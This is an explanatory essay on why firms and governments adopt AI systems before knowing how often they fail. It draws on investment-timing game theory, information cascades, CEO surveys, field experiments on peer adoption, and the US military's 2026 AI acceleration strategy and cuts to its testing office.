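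The dilemma holds whenever the airlines think the chatbot has between a 56% and a 99% chance of being reliable, whereas an airline with no rival should wait for free information unless that chance is above 89%. Below 44%, both airlines wait. Oddly, this makes both better off with a less promising chatbot. At a 40% chance of reliability, each expects to gain 5.5, more than at 60%, because neither wants to rush the chatbot into service.

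The loss of existing business matters most here, and it can happen even if nothing is wrong with the slower firm's product. Pawlina and Kort (2003), in *Strategic Capital Budgeting*, model two firms that sell the same good and can each buy equipment that lowers its production cost. Suppose customers buy nothing at a price of 10, the price falls by 1 for each extra unit on sale, and the equipment cuts the cost of a unit from 4 to 1. Their formulas give each firm a profit of 4 per period before either buys the equipment. If only one buys it, that firm earns 16 and the other earns 1. If both buy it, each earns 9. The slower firm loses three quarters of its profit when its rival buys first, because the rival can sell more at a lower price.

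In the airline example, the dilemma disappears if the slower airline would lose less than about 57. Suppose it would lose 40. Being left behind then costs 21.8 on average, less than the 31 it would lose by deploying alongside its rival. One airline should deploy and the other should wait, but each would prefer to be the one that deploys. The irrecoverable cost, which was a reason to wait when the airline had no rival, can now work in its favor. Once an airline has visibly spent the money, it is unlikely to withdraw, so its rival does better to wait. Smit and Trigeorgis, in *Quantifying the Strategic Option Value of Technology Investments*, describe this as a conflict between the value of flexibility and that of early commitment. They also warn that both firms could commit at once and end up worse off.

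Regulators, insurers or customers can change how much a firm gains by launching early. The payoffs also depend on the industry, because in some industries one firm's failure harms its rivals too, for instance by leading to stricter rules for all of them.

### How early a race makes firms move

Firms usually choose when to adopt a technology, and can watch each other as they do. *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) studies two such firms. *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002), a survey of the field, explains the reasoning. The cost of adopting falls over time, and one date would be best for adopting first. But if one firm plans to adopt on that date, the other gains by adopting slightly earlier, which gives the first firm a reason to move earlier still. This continues back to the date at which leading is worth no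 more than following. Economists call moving early to forestall a rival *pre-emption*.

A formula from Mason and Weeds (2009), in *Investment, Uncertainty and Pre-emption*, shows how much this can matter when a project's value is uncertain. Let *V* be what a system would be worth, in multiples of its cost, to a firm that would always be its only user. Suppose that once both firms use it, each gets half of that value. Take the same 4% rates and 20% volatility as before, so that *b* is 2. The follower waits until *V* is 4, when its half is worth twice the cost. Before then, the two positions are worth:

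Leading: *V* − 1 − *V*²/8

Following: *V*²/16

The term *V*²/8 is what the leader expects to lose when the follower arrives. The two values are equal when *V* is 1.33, so the leader invests then. (The match with the earlier threshold of 1.33 is a coincidence.) A firm with guaranteed first place would wait until *V* reached 2. When *V* is 1.33, guaranteed first place would be worth 22% of the project's cost, but without the guarantee each firm expects only 11%, because the threat of pre-emption halves the value of going first.

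For a firm with no rival, greater uncertainty raises the threshold for investing without limit. Mason and Weeds find that if a leader under threat from a rival keeps some advantage after the follower arrives, its threshold has a ceiling however uncertain the project is. In some cases, more uncertainty makes that leader invest earlier. A firm in a race may therefore give little weight to how much it still has to learn.

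*Option Exercise Games* (Grenadier, 2002) models several firms that supply one market. It finds that competition removes almost all the value of waiting, so firms invest when a project is worth barely more than its cost. Back and Paulsen (2009) objected that each firm in this model follows its investment plan even when a rival departs from its own, which real firms wouldn't do. *Strategic Irreversible Investment* (Steg, 2024) allows the firms to react. If they simply invest whenever the market price reaches a fixed level, they fall into a "preemption trap" in which new investment earns nothing beyond its cost. But if any extra investment by one firm would lead the other to invest more too, neither gains much by investing first, and some of the value of waiting remains.

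The airlines' dilemma can also disappear if they can react quickly. Suppose each would see the other's launch at once and could copy it within days. If one airline deployed, the other would follow immediately, because losing 31 is better than losing 38.2. The first airline would then lose 31 instead of gaining 44, so it would do better to wait as long as its rival also waited. Fudenberg and Tirole likewise find that both firms may adopt late and together if the gain from adopting first is small enough.

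Rivalry can even make firms wait longer than a firm with no competitors would. In Weeds's model, two firms decide when to start research on the same patent. Starting first gives a firm a better chance of winning, but it also gives the other a reason to start soon. Both may therefore wait to avoid setting off a race. Pawlina and Kort find that firms race when the irrecoverable cost is low and wait together when it is high. By that reasoning, airlines are more likely to race to deploy a chatbot they can rent and connect in a week than a system that requires them to rebuild their booking software.

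More competitors do not always make firms invest sooner. Chevalier-Roignant and colleagues report a model by Bouis and others in which the first firm to invest does so later when there are three firms than when there are two, though still earlier than a monopolist would. The leader waits longer because the presence of a third firm makes the second invest sooner, which shortens the leader's time alone in the market.

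Hoppe found few empirical studies that test these models directly. The clearest evidence she cites for pre-emption is Genesove's (1999) study of American newspapers deciding whether to buy offset printing presses in the 1960s. In markets where one of two newspapers had closed, the survivor was less likely to adopt the new presses. But Karshenas and Stoneman (1993), who studied computer-controlled machine tools in Britain, found little sign that a firm's place in the order of adoption mattered. Pre-emption happens in some markets, but a model alone can't show that it is happening in a particular one.

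### When it is better to go second

Now suppose that an airline that deploys late loses no business and can still earn 115 from a reliable chatbot, and that the airlines can learn whether the chatbot is reliable only if one of them deploys it. The airline that deploys first expects 0.6 × 115 − 100 = −31. The second airline pays for the chatbot only if it worked for the first, so it expects 0.6 × (115 − 100) ÷ 1.1 = 8.2. Each airline therefore waits for the other, and neither learns whether the chatbot is reliable.

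With only two airlines, caution wastes nothing, because the leader would lose more than the follower would gain. But with more potential followers, the same caution can leave the group worse off. For example, suppose five hospitals in different cities could each earn 115 from a reliable system. A hospital that went first would lose 31 on average, but the other four would gain a total of 32.7 from watching it. The group would benefit if one hospital went first, yet none would volunteer. The other four would gain from an *information spillover*, which is knowledge that one organisation's use of a system gives to others who did not pay for it.

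Firms can delay even when going first would be profitable. If the airlines think the chatbot has a 90% chance of being reliable, the leader expects a payoff of 3.5 and the follower 12.3. Both would rather deploy than never have a chatbot, but each hopes the other will go first. Economists call this a *war of attrition*. If the airlines behave alike and choose once a year, in equilibrium each has only a 3.5% chance of deploying in any year. On average, more than 13 years would pass before either launched the chatbot.

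That delay occurs only if neither airline knows which will go first. If both expect the same airline to go first, that airline deploys immediately, since waiting would only postpone its gain. Kirpalani and Madsen (2023), in *Strategic investment evaluation*, find a similar result when two firms also decide how quickly to investigate a project. Each firm has a reason to rely on the other's research and delay its own investment, and the two firms behave differently in the equilibrium with the highest total payoff.

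A follower can also learn from a leader's decision before there are any results. *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment* (Chamley and Gale, 1994) models investors who each have some private information about whether conditions are good and reveal it by investing. One investor's choice doesn't affect another's profits, but investors still wait to see what others do, and the delay is costly. Ohio State University lecture notes on the article give the example of a recession in which firms have risky but profitable projects and wait for others to invest. If they all wait, nobody learns that conditions have improved, and the recession continues. In the case of AI, a hospital's decision to deploy a system shows that the hospital thought it good enough, but only the hospital's records of use can show how often the system fails.

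### What decides between a race and a waiting game

Thijssen, Huisman and Kort (2003), in *The Effects of Information on Strategic Investment and Welfare*, put both incentives in one model. A project is good with probability *p* and otherwise worthless. If it is good, the leader earns more than the follower. If it is bad, only the leader has paid the cost, *I*, because the follower sees the result before deciding. If *U*ₗ and *U*ᶠ are what the leader and the follower earn from a good project before paying the cost, going first is better when:

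*p* × (*U*ₗ − *U*ᶠ) > (1 − *p*) × *I*

Going first is better than waiting when the expected value of the head start exceeds the expected saving from letting someone else make the mistake. With a 60% chance of success and a cost of 100, the head start must be worth more than 66.7 if the project succeeds. At a 90% chance, the threshold falls to 11.1. The head start is more valuable when customers rarely switch suppliers, and following is safer when the irrecoverable cost is large.

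Good news about a system's reliability can turn a waiting game into a race, even if the market has not changed. Suppose a head start is worth 30, so that going first is better once the chance of success exceeds 77%. At 60%, both firms prefer to follow. Then both see a public report that the system is reliable, and such reports are right 70% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance of success rises to 78%, and each firm now wants to be first. An outsider might mistake this rush for a response to new competition.

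*Second-mover advantage in the strategic adoption of new technology under uncertainty* (Hoppe, 2000) presents an earlier model with a related result. In its version of Fudenberg and Tirole's race, the firms don't know whether the technology works until one of them adopts it, and then they all find out. The firms race and end up with equal payoffs if the probability of success is above a critical value, but below that value the second firm to adopt does better than the first. A small fall in the probability to below the critical value can raise both firms' payoffs, because it ends a wasteful race. The airlines with the less promising chatbot benefited in the same way.

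Competition can make it better to deploy early even when AI is steadily improving, although in Tewari's model such improvement often favours the firm that waits. Hoppe describes work with Lehmann-Grube on two firms that each decide when to enter a market with a new product, whose quality depends on the date of entry. If quality rises over time at no cost to the firms, they always race to enter first, because a period as the only seller is worth more than a better product later. If the firms must pay enough for the improvement themselves, it is better to enter second. Most adopters are closer to the first case, since AI developers pay for the improvements. But the firms in this model can't upgrade after they enter, and they know how good their product is, so we can infer little from it about firms that are unsure how often a system fails.

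The assumption that one firm's adoption shows every other firm whether a technology is reliable is doubtful for AI. A rival can usually see that an airline's chatbot is still running, but not how many wrong answers it has given. Suppose that airlines withdraw only half of the unreliable chatbots within a year. A chatbot still in service after that year has a 75% chance of being reliable, up from 60%. A follower that could earn 115 from a reliable chatbot would then expect to earn 86, less than the cost of 100, so it still would not adopt. *Learning and the Timing of New Technology Adoption* (2020) models a similar effect, in which the speed of learning depends on how much the first firm sells. If early users hide their failures, or use the system too little to notice them, rivals have less to gain by waiting. They may then adopt sooner while knowing less.

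Better information does not always improve the outcome. In simulations by Thijssen and colleagues, two competing firms produce more total benefit for themselves and their customers than a monopolist does when news about the project is rare or inaccurate. The monopolist does better when news is frequent and accurate, because the competing firms invest before they have received information that would be worth waiting for. If both invest at once in a bad project, both lose what they spent. The result depends on how well the simulation represents real markets, but it is a reason to doubt that competing firms will make full use of better tests.

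### Imitation without a prize for being first

Firms may also adopt a system one after another even when none gains by being early or loses by being late. One possible cause is an *information cascade*, in which each firm reasonably gives more weight to what others have done than to its own evidence. Chevalier-Roignant and colleagues describe a 1999 model by Grenadier in which firms infer what other firms know from those firms' investments, and may ignore their own information and follow the others.

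Suppose an AI system is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable, and deploying it is worthwhile if the chance that it is reliable is above 50%. Firms decide in turn. Each runs a private test that is right 70% of the time and can see whether earlier firms deployed, but not their test results or any failures. If the odds are exactly even, a firm follows its own test. If the first two firms deploy, the third can infer that both had good results. Even if its own result is bad, that cancels only one good result, and the chance that the system is reliable is still 70%. The third firm therefore deploys whatever its own test shows, and so does every firm after it.

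With these numbers, every later firm ends up using an unreliable system about 16% of the time. If a hundred firms pooled their test results instead, the majority result would almost never be wrong. Once the cascade starts, further adoptions add no evidence, because those firms would deploy whatever their own tests showed. A vendor's list of a thousand customers may therefore provide no more evidence than the first two adoptions. But later firms know that a cascade rests on little evidence, so one credible public report of failures can end it.

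Managers may imitate other firms for the sake of their careers, even when they don't believe those firms know better. David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein modelled this in *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990). In their model, employers judge managers' ability by their decisions as well as their results. Able managers tend to agree because they tend to see the same truth, while the judgements of less able managers are closer to random. A manager who departs from the majority therefore looks less able. If everyone makes the same choice and it fails, employers can blame bad luck that misled even good managers.

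An airline executive may privately think that a chatbot has a 40% chance of being reliable, too low to justify deploying it. If every other airline has deployed one, the executive risks little by joining them, because a failure would affect the whole industry. Refusing is riskier, because if the chatbots work, the executive will be the only one who missed the opportunity. The executive may therefore deploy the chatbot even though the airline would do better to wait.

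Publishing failure rates could end a cascade, but it might not change this executive's decision, because the executive already suspects that the chatbot is unreliable. The executive's motive also differs from the fear of losing customers. An airline competing for customers would benefit from a reliable chatbot even if no outsider knew about it, but an executive trying to avoid blame needs others to see that the airline did what its competitors did.

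## Do firms adopt AI because they fear falling behind?

Many chief executives say that they do, at least in part. IBM (2025) surveyed 2,000 chief executives in 33 countries between February and April 2025, and 64% acknowledged that the risk of falling behind leads them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understand the value. This statement is easy to agree with because it covers only "some technologies", so an executive who once bought software in a hurry could accept it. It also concerns value, and a firm can know how often a system fails without knowing what it is worth. Only 37% of the same executives thought it better to be "fast and wrong" than "right and slow" in adopting technology, and 65% said their organisation was choosing uses of AI by expected return.

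For *As AI Investments Surge, CEOs Take the Lead* (2026), the consultancy Boston Consulting Group (BCG) asked 640 chief executives which statement best reflected how they felt about investing in AI. The table covers two of the statements and gives the share of executives who chose each.

| Region | "Confident that AI will pay off" | "Pressured to act or risk falling behind" |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 44% | 26% |
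| United States | 52% | 23% |
| France, Germany, Italy and Spain | 61% | 19% |
| Middle East and Africa | 63% | 15% |
| Japan | 70% | 20% |
| Greater China | 73% | 8% |
| India | 76% | 3% |

BCG's contrast between a confident East and a West under pressure doesn't fit Japan, where executives felt about as much pressure as those in Europe. The national samples are also small, averaging 40 respondents each (640 across 16 markets). At that size, 3% is about one person, and 26% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. The gap between Britain and India is probably too wide to be chance, but the order of Japan, Europe and the United States means little.

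The share of executives who cite competitive pressure depends more on the question's wording than on their country. In IBM's *Indian CEOs Double Down on AI Investments to Drive Long Term Innovation*, 69% of Indian chief executives agreed that the risk of falling behind drives some of their investment, compared with the 3% who chose pressure in BCG's survey. Both figures may be accurate, because an executive can agree with IBM's statement and still pick confidence when only one answer is allowed. Other questions mix fear of rivals with attraction to the gains. In Britain and Ireland, 64% of chief executives told IBM that the potential productivity gains were so great that they had to accept significant risk to stay competitive.

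In Cisco's *How CEOs see AI in 2026*, 65% of 2,500 chief executives in 23 countries feared that their business was missing opportunities because it invested too little. Davison (2026), in *CEOs want to ramp up their AI spending as FOMO kicks on*, puts the figure from Cisco's research at 67%, up from 57% a year earlier. But 60% of Cisco's respondents also said that AI had beaten their expectations in 2025, so their desire to spend more may come from good results rather than fear.

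All three sponsors profit from the worry they measure. IBM sells AI software and consulting, BCG sells advice on AI strategy, and Cisco sells the network equipment that AI systems run on.

### Signs of caution

Dataiku, which sells software for running AI from many vendors, found nearly the opposite of what Cisco found. Dataiku's *78% of CEOs Say AI Could Cost Them Their Job* (2026) reports a Harris Poll survey of 900 chief executives in eight countries in February and March 2026. Of these executives, 65% worried more about over-investing before a clear leader emerges among competing vendors, and 35% worried more about under-investing while they wait for one.

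The two results are compatible, since people can have both worries and Dataiku asked which was greater. Both results also suit their sponsors' businesses, because chief executives who fear spending too little are good prospects for an equipment seller, and those who fear committing to the wrong vendor are good prospects for Dataiku.

The same survey provides the closest evidence on whether firms adopt AI before they understand its reliability. Only 31% of the chief executives were confident about deploying AI agents at scale, yet 83% planned to put agents into full production in 2026. At least 52% therefore planned to put agents into full production without being confident about deploying them at scale. Some of them may have doubted their budgets or staff rather than the agents, and the figures don't show why they were going ahead.

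Dataiku also reports that confidence fell from 41% a year earlier. Dataiku's *Global AI Confessions Report* (2025) covered about 500 chief executives in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. The 2026 survey added the United Arab Emirates, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, so part of the fall may come from the new countries.

*The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) describes a sharper change between two surveys by the technology news site VentureBeat. In July 2026, 75% of respondents whose organisations used autonomous agents said that they let agents change live systems based on automated checks alone, or were building towards that within a year. In August, 56% said so. The share expecting to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%.

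These were separate groups of readers and panel members who chose to take part, 140 of them in August. Plumb checked whether the fall came from the August group containing more people with the final say over AI purchases, but found an even larger fall among those people, from 88% to 61%. Over the same period, the share using OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59%. Few organisations change their tools or approval rules that fast, so the two groups probably differed in other ways too. The surveys are decent evidence that many firms in August wanted a person to approve changes, but weak evidence that firms became more cautious over the summer.

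### How pressure reaches the people who decide

A board may push its chief executive to adopt AI faster than the chief executive wants to. The Next Web's *Most CEOs think their boards are rushing AI* describes a BCG survey of 351 chief executives and 274 board members at companies with at least $100 million in annual revenue. Among the chief executives, 61% said their boards were pushing AI too fast, more than half said hype was distorting the boards' judgement, and one in three said their board overestimated which human abilities AI can replace. The chief executives thought 35% of their performance evaluation depended on returns from AI, while board members put the share at 27%. Some chief executives may therefore be responding to more pressure than their boards intend.

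The survey doesn't show who is right about the pace. A chief executive who has fallen behind schedule has a reason to call the board impatient.

Other surveys differ on how common the pressure is. Dataiku's press release gives two figures, 62% and 67%, for the share of chief executives worldwide whose boards press for measurable results from AI. *AI Isn't Keeping CEOs Up at Night* (Michelman, 2026) reports that only about a quarter of the chief executives in another BCG survey felt high or very high pressure to deliver financial value from AI within six months. Getting value from AI ranked ninth among 11 sources of stress, well below growth and costs. The six-month deadline explains some of the difference between the surveys.

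A board that demands measurable results and checks them gives the chief executive a reason to find out whether an AI system works before launching it. The pressure that shortens testing comes from boards that want AI in use by a certain date. None of these surveys separates the two demands.

Executives' careers are also at stake. Half of the chief executives in BCG's January survey believed that their job stability depended on getting AI right. Dataiku (2026) found that 85% of chief information officers, who run companies' computer systems, expected their pay to depend on measurable results from AI. In the same survey, 74% regretted at least one major choice of AI vendor or platform in the previous 18 months. But pressure from above doesn't always get a system into use, as 85% also said that difficulty tracing or explaining what AI had done had already delayed or stopped projects.

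Directors seem more eager than chief executives, and Michelman notes that chief executives are more enthusiastic than the executives who report to them. One explanation is that enthusiasm fades with use. Übellacker (2025), in *Making Sense of AI Limitations*, interviewed seven people who put AI into organisations and concluded that first-hand experience of its limits makes expectations more realistic and increases trust. Seven interviews are too few to establish a general pattern, and Übellacker didn't set out to study boards. Still, a director who has seen only a demonstration could plausibly expect more than an employee who has spent a month correcting the system's mistakes.

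Investors may also push firms to adopt AI. *Equity Prices the Opportunity, Debt Prices the Risk* (Gandhi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that share values rose after ChatGPT's release at firms whose workforces were more exposed to generative AI. Exposure means how much of the employees' work AI could affect, so a firm could be highly exposed without having bought any AI. A manager might reasonably feel that shareholders expected the firm to adopt it.

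It is less clear whether shareholders reward firms that adopt AI. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) compares large American companies' use of AI with their market value relative to the cost of their assets. The link is much weaker when each firm is compared with itself over time. This suggests that highly valued firms are more likely to adopt AI, rather than that adopting AI raises a firm's value.

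Advisers and vendors add to the pressure. In the foreword to IBM's 2025 study, the company's vice chairman, Gary Cohn, wrote that leaders who weren't using AI and their own data were "making a conscious business decision not to compete". In its January report, BCG advises chief executives to make their organisation "the disruptor, not the disrupted", although BCG also found that boards are in too much of a hurry.

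In Dataiku's survey, 56% of chief executives said their competitors had stronger AI strategies than their own. Executives can see a rival's announcements but not its failed pilots, so they will tend to compare their own firm's troubles with other firms' publicity.

### What exposed firms did with their money

Early evidence suggests that fear of falling behind isn't the main force behind AI adoption. If it were, the firms that AI could change most should have been the first to spend more. Tewari reports that Gandhi and co-authors, in separate work from 2026, found that firms whose workforces were more exposed to generative AI reduced investment after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. They interpret this as firms holding back spending they couldn't recover because they didn't yet know what AI would do to their business.

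Evidence from the bond market gives this reading some support. Gandhi and colleagues found that the extra interest lenders demanded from a firm over safe borrowers grew by nearly 0.08 percentage points for each standard deviation of exposure. They argue that ChatGPT's release gave firms a real option to restructure their workforces. Shareholders would get most of the gain if a restructuring succeeded, while lenders would only be repaid, and could lose money if it failed.

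But a fall in total investment doesn't show that these firms were slow to adopt AI. A company can cancel a new office building while subscribing to a chatbot, and the subscription would usually count as a running cost rather than investment. Interest rates were also rising steeply in late 2022, which may have affected firms with many office workers differently from factories or farms. The result is stronger evidence against a general rush to invest than against a rush to use AI.

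*The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) uses share prices from before the end of September 2025 to estimate how exposed each firm was to AI, then tracks capital spending over three quarters ending between October 2025 and June 2026. More exposed firms increased that spending faster, even among similar firms in the same industry. In the same comparison, their research spending did not grow measurably faster.

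Perhaps firms waited three years and then invested once they knew more, as real options theory would predict, or perhaps they became more afraid of falling behind. The two studies measure exposure differently, one by employees' work and the other by share prices, so the firms that cut investment in 2022 may not be the ones that raised it in 2025. Capital spending also includes data centres, which some firms build to sell AI to others.

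### Why firms that adopt together may not be afraid

The fact that most firms in an industry adopt AI within a year or two doesn't show that they are reacting to each other. Suppose 100 airlines fly separate routes and never compete. A chatbot would save each of them $110,000, and it costs $130,000 this year and $90,000 next year. All 100 will buy it next year, when it costs less than it saves, even though none of them considered what the others were doing.

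Rivals may adopt AI at the same time because of a common cause, such as a fall in price, a much better model, or a regulator permitting a use it had banned. Firms in the same industry also tend to have similar assets that make AI useful. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) finds that listed companies were more likely to adopt OpenAI's product for organisations if they had built up more spending per employee on research, software, or sales and administration. Outside technology and research-heavy companies, only the link with research remained statistically clear. Rivals with similar software and laboratories could easily adopt in the same year for that reason alone.

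Even a perfect record of each firm's reasoning might not separate fear from expected profit, because a firm can include the threat from a rival when it estimates profit. In the earlier dilemma, each of two airlines deployed a chatbot at an expected loss because staying out would have cost it more. Either chief executive could truthfully choose "pressured" in BCG's survey and also say that the airline had picked the option with the best expected return. Without a rival, each airline would have waited for better information, and that difference is what matters for reliability.

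### Experiments on rivals' choices

Researchers can avoid the problem of common causes by randomly changing what firms believe about their rivals. Baumann, Cullen and colleagues did this in *Innovation without borders*, using a regular survey by the European Central Bank and the European Commission in late 2025. They asked 3,316 firms in 12 countries to estimate what share of similar firms had invested in AI, both in their own country and in Germany, France and Italy. They then told a random half of the firms the true figures from an earlier round of the survey. Finally, they asked every firm what share of its investment over the next year would go to AI.

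Firms that received the figures planned to devote 10.13% of their investment to AI, against 8.33% for the others. The researchers chose the recipients at random, so a price cut or a new model can't explain the gap. They estimate that when a firm expects one percentage point more of its domestic peers to invest in AI, it raises its own planned share by 0.57 points. Expectations about foreign peers had no measurable effect. Since firms had received both figures, this is some reassurance that they weren't simply giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

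Before the experiment, the firms guessed on average that about 16% of similar domestic firms had invested in AI, which was about 14 percentage points too low. This fits poorly with the idea that firms everywhere believe their rivals are ahead. But the chief executives in the commercial surveys mostly run large companies and may hear far more about their competitors' plans.

The response could also come from learning rather than fear. A hotel owner who hears that half of the country's hotels have invested in AI may worry about losing guests, or may conclude that AI must be useful for hotels. Either motive would produce a stronger response to domestic firms, which compete more directly and work under more similar conditions. Baumann and colleagues found a stronger effect where the domestic market was less dominated by a few firms, which fits the competition explanation, but they call this evidence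 only suggestive.

An earlier experiment by an overlapping team had different results. *The Innovation Race* (Cullen, Faia and colleagues, 2025) used a Bank of Italy survey of around 3,000 firms and told half of them how many of their competitors had adopted advanced technologies. This raised the share planning to adopt robots by 6.7 percentage points but had no significant effect on plans to adopt AI, although the researchers can't rule out a modest one. They suggest that many firms already planned to adopt AI, leaving less room for an increase, or that firms treat news about their peers more cautiously when a technology is still experimental. The effects were, if anything, somewhat larger in more concentrated markets, the reverse of the later result, but the difference was too imprecise to be strong evidence. Cullen and colleagues conclude that learning must play some part.

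The Italian result doesn't rule out that competition hurries firms into AI, because information about rivals changes the plans of only those firms whose decision depends on how many rivals adopt. Either of the two airlines would have deployed whatever its rival did, so telling it that its rival had deployed would have made no difference. The experiment would have recorded no effect, even though competition was the only reason the airlines hurried.

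A better design would first give every firm the same detailed record of how well a system works, including how often it fails, and then tell a random half how many competitors use it. Firms would learn little about the technology from that number, so any response to it would more likely come from fear of losing customers or of looking foolish. To separate those two fears, researchers could vary whether outsiders can see that a firm has adopted the system, which should matter most to managers who want to avoid blame. They should also compare these firms with ones that have no competitors, such as water companies with a local monopoly, to detect pressure so strong that news about rivals adds nothing to it.

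Both experiments measured plans to adopt or invest, but a firm may buy a system sooner without testing it any less. To find out whether fear of rivals leads firms to deploy AI before they understand its reliability, researchers would also need to follow the same firms until launch and record how many trials each one ran first and what failure rate it would accept.

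## Why do governments adopt systems whose failure rates they do not know?

Governments, like firms, put AI systems into use without knowing how often they fail. Firms may hurry because they fear losing customers, but most public agencies can't lose theirs. A person who claims unemployment benefit, for example, can't take the claim to another welfare office that makes fewer mistakes. Such an agency should therefore be in less of a hurry than a firm, since it can run a trial without being replaced and watch other cities or countries go first. Governments may hurry anyway out of rivalry with other states, to cut costs, or to look modern.

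An agency without competitors also gets less warning when a system fails. A bad chatbot may eventually reduce an airline's ticket sales, but it won't reduce the number of claimants at a welfare office. Claimants and taxpayers bear the losses, and the officials who chose the system seldom do. Suppose software saves a department $10 million a year in staff costs and wrongly takes $15 million from claimants who never appeal. The department's accounts show a gain of $25 million, and more errors in its favour would make the software look even better.

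Armed forces can't learn from their rivals' failures as airlines can, because armies hide their failures from their enemies. An army that waits for a rival to adopt a system first therefore learns little, and falling behind could lose it a war. It also sees a rival's parades and announcements but few of its cancelled projects, so it may well overestimate the rival's progress.

### The American military strategy of January 2026

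The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War (2026), made an unusually explicit case for speed in a strategy memo of 9 January. Its secretary, Pete Hegseth, called military AI a race and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memo doesn't define alignment. In AI research the word means that a system does what its makers or users intend, so Hegseth probably meant that the department should accept systems that sometimes don't. The memo also gives no estimate of either risk, so the comparison is a judgement.

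Hegseth told the department's AI office to have the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for buying them. He listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to rapid use, and set up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. In a speech reported by Lopez in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said the department would now treat barriers in testing as "operational risks".

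The strategy also responds to rivalry with other countries by making offices compete with each other. The AI office ranks projects by speed and impact, and military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review. A commander who doubts that a system works therefore has a reason to include it in an exercise anyway, much like the airline executive who deploys a chatbot to avoid being the only one without one.

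The projects differ greatly in how much harm a failure could do. The official announcement, the Department of War's *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, lists seven. They include chatbots for the department's three million personnel and AI agents that support decisions from campaign planning to the "kill chain", the process of finding and striking a target. The 30-day target applies equally to all seven.

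Thirty days can be enough for a simple test. A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 calls for 2,500 hours of checking, which fifteen people could do in a month of working days if they already had suitable test cases with known answers. Three people would need about five months. The number of testers may therefore matter more than the deadline, and the department had cut that number before it announced the strategy.

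In May 2025 Hegseth ordered cuts to the office that independently oversees weapons testing. The office's authorised civilian posts fell from 89 to 30 within a month, then rose to 45 by January 2026, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* gives the starting number as 126. The list of weapon programmes the office oversees also shrank, from 265 to 173, for several reasons. Staff told GAO that the cuts made weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. They had just lost many colleagues, so they aren't neutral witnesses, but GAO itself concluded that the office could oversee less.

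Rivalry explains these cuts less well than it explains the 30-day target. Defense News reports that Hegseth projected savings of $300 million a year in his order, though he also promised a more lethal and efficient military. An official concerned only with a race could have kept the testers and asked them to work faster.

The department was also behind on its plan for responsible AI, a set of 64 tasks it published in 2022. GAO found 29 of them unfinished in April 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026). The department had meant to complete 76% by the end of September 2025, but more than six months later it had completed about 55%, so the delay began before the new strategy. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the division responsible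 had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. That month the department counted 378 uses of AI, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*.

### What followed

*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that the department missed its own July deadline for first demonstrations of the seven projects. But it was already using AI in war. In Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran in 2026, commanders used Anthropic's model Claude through a targeting platform called Maven to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. If ten teams had shared the checking equally, each would have had about 14 minutes per target. At 5,000 targets a day, which the Maven programme says it has since reached, each team would have less than three minutes.

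The latest public figures on Maven's accuracy come from 2024, when it correctly identified 60% of objects in an army evaluation and human analysts identified 84%. Kane and Chaudhry say that nobody inside or outside the programme can tell how many of its identifications in the Iran campaign were right. Outsiders would find that hard to establish, since the military may hold unpublished figures. Chaudhry also works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. The 60% figure is also a poor guide to how many strikes would go wrong, because it doesn't separate objects that Maven missed from those it mislabelled, and people review targets before a strike.

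Officials have since ordered both faster deployment and more testing. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, directs security agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also requires AI systems to be reliable, gives officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing them, and calls for an update of the Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons. The existing version, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), requires testing and a way for people to intervene if a weapon starts to behave in unintended ways.

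Some of the testing capacity may be coming. The department has asked companies for software that can test AI models continuously, with benchmarks that are hard to game, according to ExecutiveGov. Congress included nearly two dozen AI provisions in its defence act for 2026 (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). Many speed up adoption, while others require standards, policies and a committee of senior officials to set policy on evaluating AI. In August, however, Kane and Chaudhry wrote that the department had missed the deadlines for three bodies that the act authorised: a place to test AI safely, an evaluation team and a governance group. Meanwhile, plans for fielding AI kept growing, and by December officials had set near-term deadlines for establishing an Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare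 Command*).

### Can delay cost lives?

The official case for speed is that soldiers and civilians may die while a useful system is still in testing. The White House order says that AI can protect troops, make strikes more precise, and keep the United States ahead of its adversaries. Emil Michael, who is in charge of the department's research, thinks the department has used too little AI in the past, according to *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026). Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* adds deterrence to the argument, since an enemy may be more willing to attack an army that has fallen behind.

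Suppose an army has a new system for shooting down drones, with a 60% chance of being reliable. If it is reliable, it will save ten soldiers a month. If it isn't, it will fire on friendly aircraft and kill eight people a month. Using it at once saves 2.8 lives a month on average. Testing it for three months, and then using it only if it proves reliable, saves nobody during the test and an average of six a month after that. If soldiers would never notice the fault in use, testing saves more lives only when the war lasts longer than about five and a half months. If they would notice it within a month and withdraw the system, using it at once saves more lives however long the war lasts.

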